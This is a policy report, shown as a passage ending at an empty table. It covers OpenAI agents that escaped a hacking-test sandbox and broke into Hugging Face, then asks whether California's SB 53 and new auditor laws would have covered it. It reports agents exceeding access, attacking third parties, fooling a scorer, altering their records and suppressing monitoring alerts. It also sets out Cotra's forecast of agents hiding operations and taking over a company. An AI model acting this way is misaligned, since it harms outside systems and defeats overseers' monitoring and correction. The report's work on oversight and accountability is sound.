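Many headlines in July said that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published the day after OpenAI's admission, reported that experts disagreed about the word. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought the agent had simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was accurate if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

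The August findings support Hobbhahn's view more than Woodward's. Staff had asked the agents to use one flaw in one program, and agents that broke into Hugging Face often wrote that doing so was not allowed. Woodward's description also fits poorly with agents sacrificing their own scores for the group, which nobody had asked them to do. But nearly everything the agents did was still aimed at passing the test, and the findings show no sign that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

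Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, still objected to the word "rogue" after the findings came out. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), broadcast on 3 September, she called the rogue-machine account the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. One can accept the investigators' findings and share some of this worry, because "rogue" focuses attention on the agents, when people at OpenAI chose the sandbox, switched off the classifiers and let the test continue after an alert.

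### Cotra's "warning shot"

Writing for herself rather than for METR, Cotra drew a much more alarming conclusion than the report did. She called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, but she was wrong about both the scale of the incident and the agents' goal.

Cotra compared July with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, when a typical case was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, passing projects on as individual runs ended. She thought another jump of that size could motivate agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they would probably be capable of it within six months. Such an operation could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As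 the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents might end up controlling the company. She wrote that July felt more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a full AI takeover.

This forecast extrapolates from two points, and the evidence from July supports only part of it. The investigators were not allowed to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what one would most want to know. Trying to pass a test is also very different from trying to control a company, though some agents did seek broader access and tools because these might be useful to the group. Cotra's argument about detection is better supported. These agents mostly tried to fool an automated scorer and left a huge amount of evidence that people could read. Agents that were trying to fool people would leave much less, and a company could also choose not to disclose what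 it found.

### The argument over access

METR had published its own proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wanted AI companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. A full investigation would cover what drove the behavior, which parts of training encouraged it and whether the company's fixes would work. As The Decoder noted, METR had already documented 44 incidents in May in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

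| Access METR proposed | Access in the OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, as OpenAI had locked away the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them supplied for the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | Out of scope |
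| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Out of scope |

METR had allowed for narrower first inquiries, which could establish basic facts while a full investigation took weeks or months. The August report fits that description. It was useful, but it barely addressed causes.

Critics wanted an investigator that would not need permission. Two of them, Arnold and Llerena, wrote in a piece covered by Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident "did so at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They proposed a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States and can issue subpoenas. The new body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Other critics said a report cannot be independent if its subject can redact it and decide whether to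 invite the investigators back.

Wijk and colleagues defended the arrangement. They thought bringing in outside researchers early was very valuable, praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing data, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". The best argument for the arrangement is its speed. The researchers were working in OpenAI's offices eight days after the company admitted responsibility, and a new federal agency might well have taken longer.

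But the investigators also said they knew while drafting that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their judgment calls, though they stood by their conclusions. This supports much of the critics' argument, because an investigator with subpoena power would not need the company's consent. Cotra doesn't seem to think voluntary access is enough either. She told Axios that the industry needed "rules of the road" that someone enforces "uniformly and fairly".

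OpenAI continued to allow outside scrutiny afterwards. In October, according to METR, a METR employee and a Redwood employee finished three weeks of stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Their work partly covered a subject that the July agreement had excluded, and it suggests that OpenAI's improved monitors needed outside testing despite the company's confidence in them.

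Outsiders can notice what agents do to other people's systems. Hugging Face detected and announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew about it, and an outside group later found the agents' activity at RubyGems. In a commentary on 8 August, Fortune (2026) argued that no independent institution would have discovered the recent hacking incidents, confirmed what had happened or required companies to disclose them, which is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face attack. But without OpenAI's cooperation, outsiders could not have seen the message board, the agents' reasoning or the number of agents involved, because those records were inside OpenAI.

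Platformer made the same point about the August disclosures, noting that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. No law required OpenAI to let in METR and Redwood either, and it could have ended their work after the first visit, when they had fewer than 300 transcripts and no confident conclusions. This lends some support to the claim that the incident showed a need for outside oversight, whether or not SB 813 and AB 1405 provide it.

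## Whether California's 2025 safety law covered the incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California already required AI developers to report certain dangerous events under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. State officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the July incident. They were probably right based on the statute's wording, though one part of the definition is open to dispute.

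### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers have extra duties if their annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million, and OpenAI's is well above that.

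A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, but OpenAI never released its research prototype.

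Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to OES need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The report is confidential, and OES will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, starting in January 2027.

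A large developer that fails to report an incident or follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect it.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Model weights:** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model does.
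- **Catastrophe:** There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** A developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception:** A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

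A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

The model-weights and loss-of-control categories both require an injury, and none is known, so neither applies even though OpenAI lost control of its agents for days. If the agents had also copied OpenAI's own weights while they had administrator access to its research cluster, the theft still would not have counted unless somebody was hurt.

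The incident did too little damage to fall under the catastrophe category. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, which is conduct the statute lists. But the known damage, consisting of stolen data and credentials and the cost of cleaning up, is far below the $1 billion threshold.

The lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) reached the same view of these three categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They also noted that New York's and Illinois's AI safety laws define a critical safety incident identically, so OpenAI would have had the same argument there.

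### The deception category

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the incident might meet some of the conditions for deception but doubted that it met them all. At the time, nobody outside the companies knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research found in August that hundreds of agents had tried to fool the scorer and that some had altered parts of their own records, which makes the case for reporting stronger.

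OpenAI could still argue that this was not deception "to subvert" its controls. The agents escaped the sandbox by exploiting software flaws, and the scorer's supposed check for cheating did not exist. But "to subvert" may refer to what the model is trying to do, whether or not it succeeds. Altering activity records also looks like an attempt to interfere with monitoring, although the changes investigators found were small and obvious.

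The law's exception for evaluations appears only in the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit that kind of deception, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena also read the exception this way and concluded that the incident arguably fell outside it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception is even less relevant to the first events in May, which happened during training.

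The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. They accepted that autonomous hacking makes serious harm more likely, but said the same of most improvements in AI capabilities. They also thought an incident with no injuries and limited financial damage was far less serious than the disasters the statute describes.

One could reply that the statute's test is what an incident demonstrates about future risk, so the small amount of damage should not settle the matter. About 700 agents joined an attack on another company without being asked to, which is quite good evidence that a more damaging attack could happen. But it is hard to say how much evidence is enough, and a company deciding whether to report itself has an obvious reason to set a high threshold.

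### The state's position

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to force AI companies to report every security breach. This is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the deception category. Snow spoke more than two weeks before METR and OpenAI published the evidence most relevant to that question.

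At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and wrote AB 1405, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has since taken a much harsher view of OpenAI's conduct, and he sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes his allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which is close to the language of the deception category. But Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, so a court could rule for him without deciding whether SB 53 required a report. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

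According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27.

Boone reports that Bonta also raised OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This may be a better test of the deception category than the July incident, because the exception for evaluations would not apply if those agents were doing ordinary work. Someone would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

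### How the definition narrowed

An earlier draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the July incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July 2025 hearing, describes that draft's definition, which was wider in several places.

| Category | Draft of July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorized access, change or theft | Only if death or bodily injury results |
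| Catastrophe | Threshold of more than 100 people or $1 billion | Threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception | No need to show increased catastrophic risk | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

Hugging Face's losses might have been enough to make the loss of control reportable under the draft, which set no minimum for financial damage. The deception category would also have been easier to meet without the condition that Arnold and Llerena found hardest.

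Legislators narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated 11 September 2025, lists the concessions, which included counting some kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it.

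There is a reasonable case for a light law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the dilemma that acting early may entrench bad rules but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use. With a narrow definition, OES also doesn't have to sort through every minor security problem at an AI company. The law's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after deployment, so legislators may not have been thinking mainly about accidents during testing.

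But a law meant to gather evidence should cover incidents in which nobody died. Arnold and Llerena argue that, in the deception category, companies must report only if a model was deceptive or dangerous, though officials often need a report to find that out. They would require companies to report loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and would let regulators adjust the rules. Since these reports are short and confidential, including more incidents should add fairly little burden. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

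On 21 August, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company defined serious incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it would not obviously cover agents taking over Artifactory or attacking OpenAI's research cluster, because neither belonged to a third party.

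An internal team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. If SB 53 had covered loss of control without injury, a report could have been due by mid-June, almost a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. The state would have learned little from a report on the break-in alone, because OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion on 20 July and announced this the next day, two weeks before that report would have been due.

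### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to pass a much stronger law the year before. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, or SB 1047, would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a large model, to be able to shut the model down fully and promptly, and to undergo annual outside audits. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

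Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the July incident, because the bill had several ways to trigger state involvement. He wrote the bill and is running for Congress, so he has some interest in saying this, but he is probably right about reporting. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, lists "critical failures of technical or administrative controls" among the bill's safety incidents. OpenAI's sandbox failure fits that description much better than it fits anything in SB 53.

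The bill, however, counted an event as a safety incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have disputed that the sandbox incident did so, much as it could dispute catastrophic risk under SB 53, but the state would not also have had to show deception.

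SB 1047 also gave developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Counted from the 27 June alert, the deadline would have been 30 June, eleven days before the break-in. OpenAI probably would not have sent a report, because the staff who investigated the alert thought the test could safely continue.

The kill switch would have been of limited help, because OpenAI could already stop its test runs and chose not to in June. A better shutdown system might have shortened the five and a half hours between the 19 July alert and the first attempts to stop the agents, but the attack on Hugging Face was over by then.

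Audits are the most promising part of Wiener's case. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start working on mandatory audits and on duties to prevent loss of control. An auditor might have noticed that thousands of supposedly separate agents shared a package store. But an annual audit could have happened months before the message board existed, so SB 1047 might have made the attack less likely but would not necessarily have prevented it.

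Newsom had given two main reasons for the veto: a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and regulation should rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. Eight California members of Congress had also urged him to intervene, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the hack that they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna said that AI was better regulated at the federal level.

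The objection about evidence was much stronger in 2024 than it is now. The objection about large models looks weaker, because Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047. The July agents also ran on the kind of model both bills were written for. Newsom's office answered the criticism by pointing to SB 53, which it said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

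### Reporting and auditing

The July incident showed that under SB 53, a company whose agents escape its control and break into another company may have no clear duty to tell the state. SB 813 and AB 1405 concern auditing rather than reporting. A reporting rule applies once a company has found a problem. An auditor can look for problems the company has missed or ignored, but won't necessarily tell the state about them.

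SB 53's weakness on auditing was also well known before July 2026. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, criticized the law for providing no systematic way to check whether companies complied, and said enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators had considered compulsory audits in 2025 and dropped them, so the idea predated the Hugging Face attack.

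This weakens but does not refute the claim that the incident caused the two September laws to pass. The most direct response to the incident would have been to widen the definition of a critical safety incident, as OpenAI proposed nine days before SB 813 cleared the legislature. That left very little time for a new amendment, and alarmed legislators might instead have voted for the AI bills already in front of them. But even if an auditor had discovered the agents' message board in June, SB 53 would not clearly have required anyone to report it to the state.

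## What the two auditor laws require

SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate the people who audit AI, and neither requires AI developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 lets the state recognize auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires auditors to register and sets rules for their work. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, will administer both laws.

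### What SB 813 sets up

An AI auditor can apply to the agency for designation as an independent verification organization. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation, according to the final text reproduced on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026).

Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the applicant at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result of the assessment.

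These are factors to consider, not fixed minimums. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, complained in a letter to McNerney that the bill required no minimum experience, no accreditation and no independent validation of an applicant's methods. The final text doesn't require them either, though the agency could add them when it writes its criteria.

Designation gives an organization no power over AI companies, so it needs a developer's agreement to see documents or examine a model. The organization may specialize in assessing risk, because the law does not require it to check compliance with state law as well. It must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, but it need not report what it found at the companies it assessed.

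The final version of SB 813 does not create a new standards commission, although some descriptions of the law mention one. The version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, would have set up a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced AI standards that went well beyond it. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards, as the Business Software Alliance noted with approval, and the successive drafts summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show the same change. GovBuddy's summary of the law and the subheading of de Boer's article *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* still describe the commission.

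Instead of the commission, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups will help identify standards, but developers don't have to follow those standards. This change weakened the bill about a month after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, though the incident could still have helped the weaker version pass.

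### What AB 1405 asks of auditors

AB 1405 requires the agency to open the AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. The final text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Registration consists mostly of disclosure. An auditor must list the California laws it audits under and any certifications it holds, and describe its services in no more than 500 words. It must also submit its standard procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are reliable. The agency publishes all this, except trade secrets, with the auditor's registration number. The auditor must show that number in its advertising.

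Auditors don't need to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience to register, but they must assign people who together have the skills for the job. This makes the registry more like a public directory than a licensing system, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The independence rules are stricter. An auditor cannot take a job if it has a financial, business or employment relationship likely to impair its judgment, though it may accept an ordinary fee. It cannot audit controls that it designed or ran for the client. It also cannot assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.

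People conducting an audit cannot seek or accept a job with the client until the audit ends. An earlier draft would also have barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards. The final law has no such waiting period, so someone could complete a favorable audit and start negotiating for a job with the company days later.

The auditor's report must give the scope and results of the audit, the evidence behind them and, where appropriate, ways to fix each deficiency. It must also describe whether the company followed its own safety protocols, where these were in scope, and disclose any important gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting evidence for at least ten years, but only has to give the report to the company it audited. The company doesn't have to publish the report or send it to the state.

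Licensed accountants must register too, but they can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. For other auditors, the agency can look into misconduct reports from the public, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own.

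The dates for the two laws are:

- **1 January 2027:** SB 813 takes effect. So does AB 1405, under California's usual rule for bills signed the year before, though its main duties come later.
- **1 January 2028:** The agency's deadline for SB 813's application requirements, criteria and procedures.
- **12 months after designation:** The earliest date on which an independent verification organization must submit its first annual report.
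- **1 January 2029:** The agency's deadline for opening the AI Auditor Registry, and the start of the ban on unregistered auditing.

### What counts as a covered AI audit

Both laws define a covered AI audit by its subject, the controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law".

SB 53 is the most relevant state law for OpenAI. An outside check on whether OpenAI follows its safety framework would be a covered AI audit. Because the framework has to address internal use, the audit could extend to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

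Much other outside scrutiny is not a covered AI audit. For example, an outsider could measure a model's hacking ability without assessing any controls that state law requires. METR and Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents did and why, under an agreement that put OpenAI's safeguards out of scope, so they could probably do the same work in 2029 without registering. An audit done only under another state's law also appears to fall outside the definition, because "state law" presumably means California's, given that auditors have to list the California laws they work under.

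AB 1405 is less clear about whether a company's own staff would have to register. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, which suggests that in-house staff are exempt. But the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered AI audit, which could include employees. The agency could use its power to make regulations to settle this.

The 2025 version of the definition, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, covered only audits that a state statute required. No California statute required an independent audit of an AI system, according to the Assembly committee's July analysis, so the registration rule would have had nothing to regulate at that point. The final definition also covers voluntary audits.

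### Whether anyone has to be audited

News reports described the audits as mandatory, but the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called that law a "voluntary flexible framework". CBS News ran the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, and StateScoop wrote of "new audit requirements".

McNerney's office is right. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organization or undergo a covered AI audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. AB 1405 imposes duties on auditors and the agency, but none on AI developers. The laws do contain audit requirements in the sense that auditors must follow certain rules, which may be what StateScoop meant.

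Companies may still feel some pressure to have an audit. Under SB 813, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. The Business Software Alliance warned that companies might get audits defensively for this reason. It wanted a guarantee that nobody could use the lack of an audit to prove negligence, and it objected that the bill didn't explain who identifies a standard or how. Under the final law, failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself, but the law includes neither the guarantee nor the explanation.

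The same provision might also discourage companies from seeking audits. AB 1405 requires an auditor to write down each deficiency it finds and, where appropriate, how to fix it. If a company ignored such a report, the report would be useful evidence for anyone who later sued.

### The July test under both laws

Neither law was in force when OpenAI tested an unreleased model on ExploitGym with its classifiers switched off. To consider the laws at their most effective, suppose both had been fully operating by spring 2026, with auditors on the registry and several independent verification organizations to choose from.

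Neither law would have required OpenAI to hire an auditor. SB 813 leaves that decision to the developer, and AB 1405 applies only once somebody offers, sells or conducts an audit. The model was unreleased, was good at hacking and had its safeguards off, but neither law requires an audit for any of these reasons.

OpenAI could have voluntarily hired an independent verification organization to examine its internal testing, although one phrase in SB 813 leaves some room for doubt. The criteria for designating these organizations refer to an AI system or model "in operation". The law does not define that phrase, and a company could argue that a prototype in a test is not in operation. But the phrase concerns the abilities an applicant has to show, not what it may examine once designated. OpenAI and the organization would have set the scope of the examination by contract, and OpenAI could have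 left ExploitGym out.

An auditor's chance of finding the warning signs would have depended on the audit's scope, its timing and OpenAI's cooperation. An auditor that visited in June and asked about recent security problems might have connected the agents' message board, which one team had seen, with the network alert of 27 June. AB 1405 would then have required the auditor to report any deficiencies within the audit's scope. But the law gives auditors no right to see a company's records. If OpenAI had withheld the alert, the auditor could have done little more than record that its access was incomplete, and only if it knew something was missing.

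An auditor working in March, before any of these signs appeared, might still have criticized the sandbox's design, but only if the audit covered a risk that OpenAI had underestimated.

Neither law would have forced anyone to disclose what the auditor found. Under AB 1405, the report would have gone to OpenAI, and the independent verification organization's annual report under SB 813 would have described its methods rather than its client. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who go to the attorney general only when they report that the auditor itself is breaking the law, so it would not have protected an employee who warned the state that OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet. Any duty for OpenAI to report would still have come from SB 53, which state officials thought did not apply.

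The ten-year record-keeping rule might have been more useful, though only after the break-in. In a lawsuit over it, an auditor's files could have given the attorney general evidence about OpenAI's controls written by someone other than OpenAI.

SB 813 would not have done much to address criticism of METR and Redwood's access either. It requires an organization to reach its conclusions free of the assessed company's control, which METR and Redwood appear to have done. But it doesn't prevent the company from choosing the scope, selecting the first records or redacting the published report, so a state-designated organization could have accepted the same terms.

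The 1 July version of SB 813 came a little closer to addressing the problem. Its advanced standards would have covered foreseeable risks from developing an AI system, measures to address those risks, and whether the developer followed its own safety protocols. These standards were also voluntary, so they would have improved an audit but not required OpenAI to have one.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

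Illinois requires what California makes optional. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or 7 July, according to another law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). Hugging Face had not disclosed the intrusion by either date, so the incident cannot have prompted the law.

The act requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify. Latham & Watkins found no equivalent duty in California or New York law, and California's two September laws did not add one.

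| | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need an audit? | No | Yes, every year, if it is large enough |
| Who may do it? | For a covered AI audit, a registered auditor from 2029 | An independent auditor with demonstrated competence |
| What may the auditor see? | Whatever the company agrees to | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Who gets the report? | The company | The company, then the state and the public in redacted form |
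| What is the penalty? | Removal from the registry, for the auditor | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation, for the developer |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has complied with the rules on its safety framework, including the duty to follow it. The framework must cover internal use, as it must under SB 53. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, but it can't refuse access to unredacted versions of anything it publishes under the act.

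If this law had been fully in force in 2026, OpenAI would have had an outside audit at some point that year. An auditor visiting in June would have been much more likely to find the warning signs than one working under the California laws, because it would have been entitled to the materials it needed. OpenAI would also have had to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. An auditor who finished in mid-June could have alerted OpenAI's leaders before the break-in, though the public might not have heard until afterwards.

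The Illinois audit also has weaknesses. It mainly checks whether a company follows a framework that the company itself wrote, so an auditor could find that a company fully complies even if its framework barely mentions test sandboxes. An annual audit can also miss a problem that develops in two months, as this one did.

### Auditors first or audits first

The case for California's approach rests partly on earlier failed attempts to require AI audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several bills that had originally required them, including a law on companion chatbots, a bill on bias in medical AI, and SB 53. Legislators removed the requirement from all three. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with few standards for audits or auditors.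 The committee inferred that the main obstacle was a lack of rules on who may conduct audits, to what standard and how independently, rather than a lack of interest in them.

A compulsory audit by someone who does not understand AI agents could be worse than none, because the company could cite it as reassurance. The work is also demanding. Even METR and Redwood's investigators needed OpenAI's own model to get through the records of the July incident, and few accounting firms could have done better at short notice.

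But the laws do not require an audit of any model, as de Boer noted in the headline, and they set no deadline for the state to decide whether to require one. A firm considering training AI auditors has to guess whether anyone will hire them. Other bills might require some audits. SB 1119, which was before the legislature in July, proposed annual audits of companion chatbots, but it would not have covered a hacking test inside OpenAI.

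The Business Software Alliance also thought California was acting in the wrong order, though it wanted less regulation rather than more. It argued that the state should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before creating a system for the organizations that provide it. This is reasonable on its own, but it is hard to reconcile with the Chamber of Commerce's complaint. A legislature that accepted both arguments could not require audits until there were proper auditors, but it also could not create a system for auditors until it had decided to require audits.

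Some of the largest AI developers were willing to go further than California did. In June, Anthropic proposed that developers of advanced AI be required to hire an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, while governments set standards for evaluators and helped to fund them. OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance but announced its support for both California bills on the day Newsom signed them. In the same post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules. These would include independent assessment and evaluation before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These positions make it harder to argue that compulsory audits were impractical for companies of their size, though the companies may prefer one national law to many state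 laws and might not have welcomed a mandate from California.

Illinois made audits compulsory but delayed them until 2028. Skadden points out that the delay gives developers time to build their compliance programs. It also gives auditors time to recruit and train, knowing they will have paying clients. This seems a better way to address the shortage of auditors than a registry with no guaranteed work, though Illinois has done less than California to define what a good auditor is.

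Companies may be able to use some of the same work to comply with both states' laws. SB 813 directs the agency to let companies reuse audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, and a developer could publish a single framework to satisfy both Illinois law and SB 53. But unless a federal law prevents it, California's largest AI companies will have to start hiring auditors under Illinois law in 2028, up to a year before California has to open its registry.

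## How the bills passed and what their backers gave as reasons

SB 813 and AB 1405 had each passed one house of the California legislature before OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the incident cannot have prompted the bills. It could still have helped them through the last stages, especially AB 1405, which had been stuck in committee for almost a year, but the votes and amendments after 21 July are only weak evidence that it did.

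### How the bills began

As introduced on 21 February 2025, SB 813 would have required occupational therapists to keep client records for ten years instead of seven. On 26 March McNerney replaced the whole text with a plan for the attorney general to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model hurt someone, the certificate would have been a defense in court.

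Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee warned in their April 2025 analysis that this amounted to "near total immunity", even for a negligent company. McNerney agreed to soften the defense to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut. The committee then passed the bill 10–0, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it in May. In January 2026 McNerney dropped the legal protection and proposed a state commission that would designate independent verification organizations. The Senate passed that version on 27 January.

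Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 changed less. From the start, it required AI auditors to sign up with the state and disclose how they worked. The Assembly passed it 62–4 in June 2025, and the Senate Appropriations Committee held it that August.

In June 2026 the two authors, Sen. Jerry McNerney and Bauer-Kahan, announced that they were working together. McNerney's office published a statement in which Bauer-Kahan described the bills as a joint framework of verified auditors and known standards, and they said they planned to amend AB 1405. They were therefore planning to revive the stalled bill before anyone outside the two companies knew about the incident.

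### Before and after 21 July

The dates and votes below come from LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) for SB 813 and from CalMatters for AB 1405.

| Date | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
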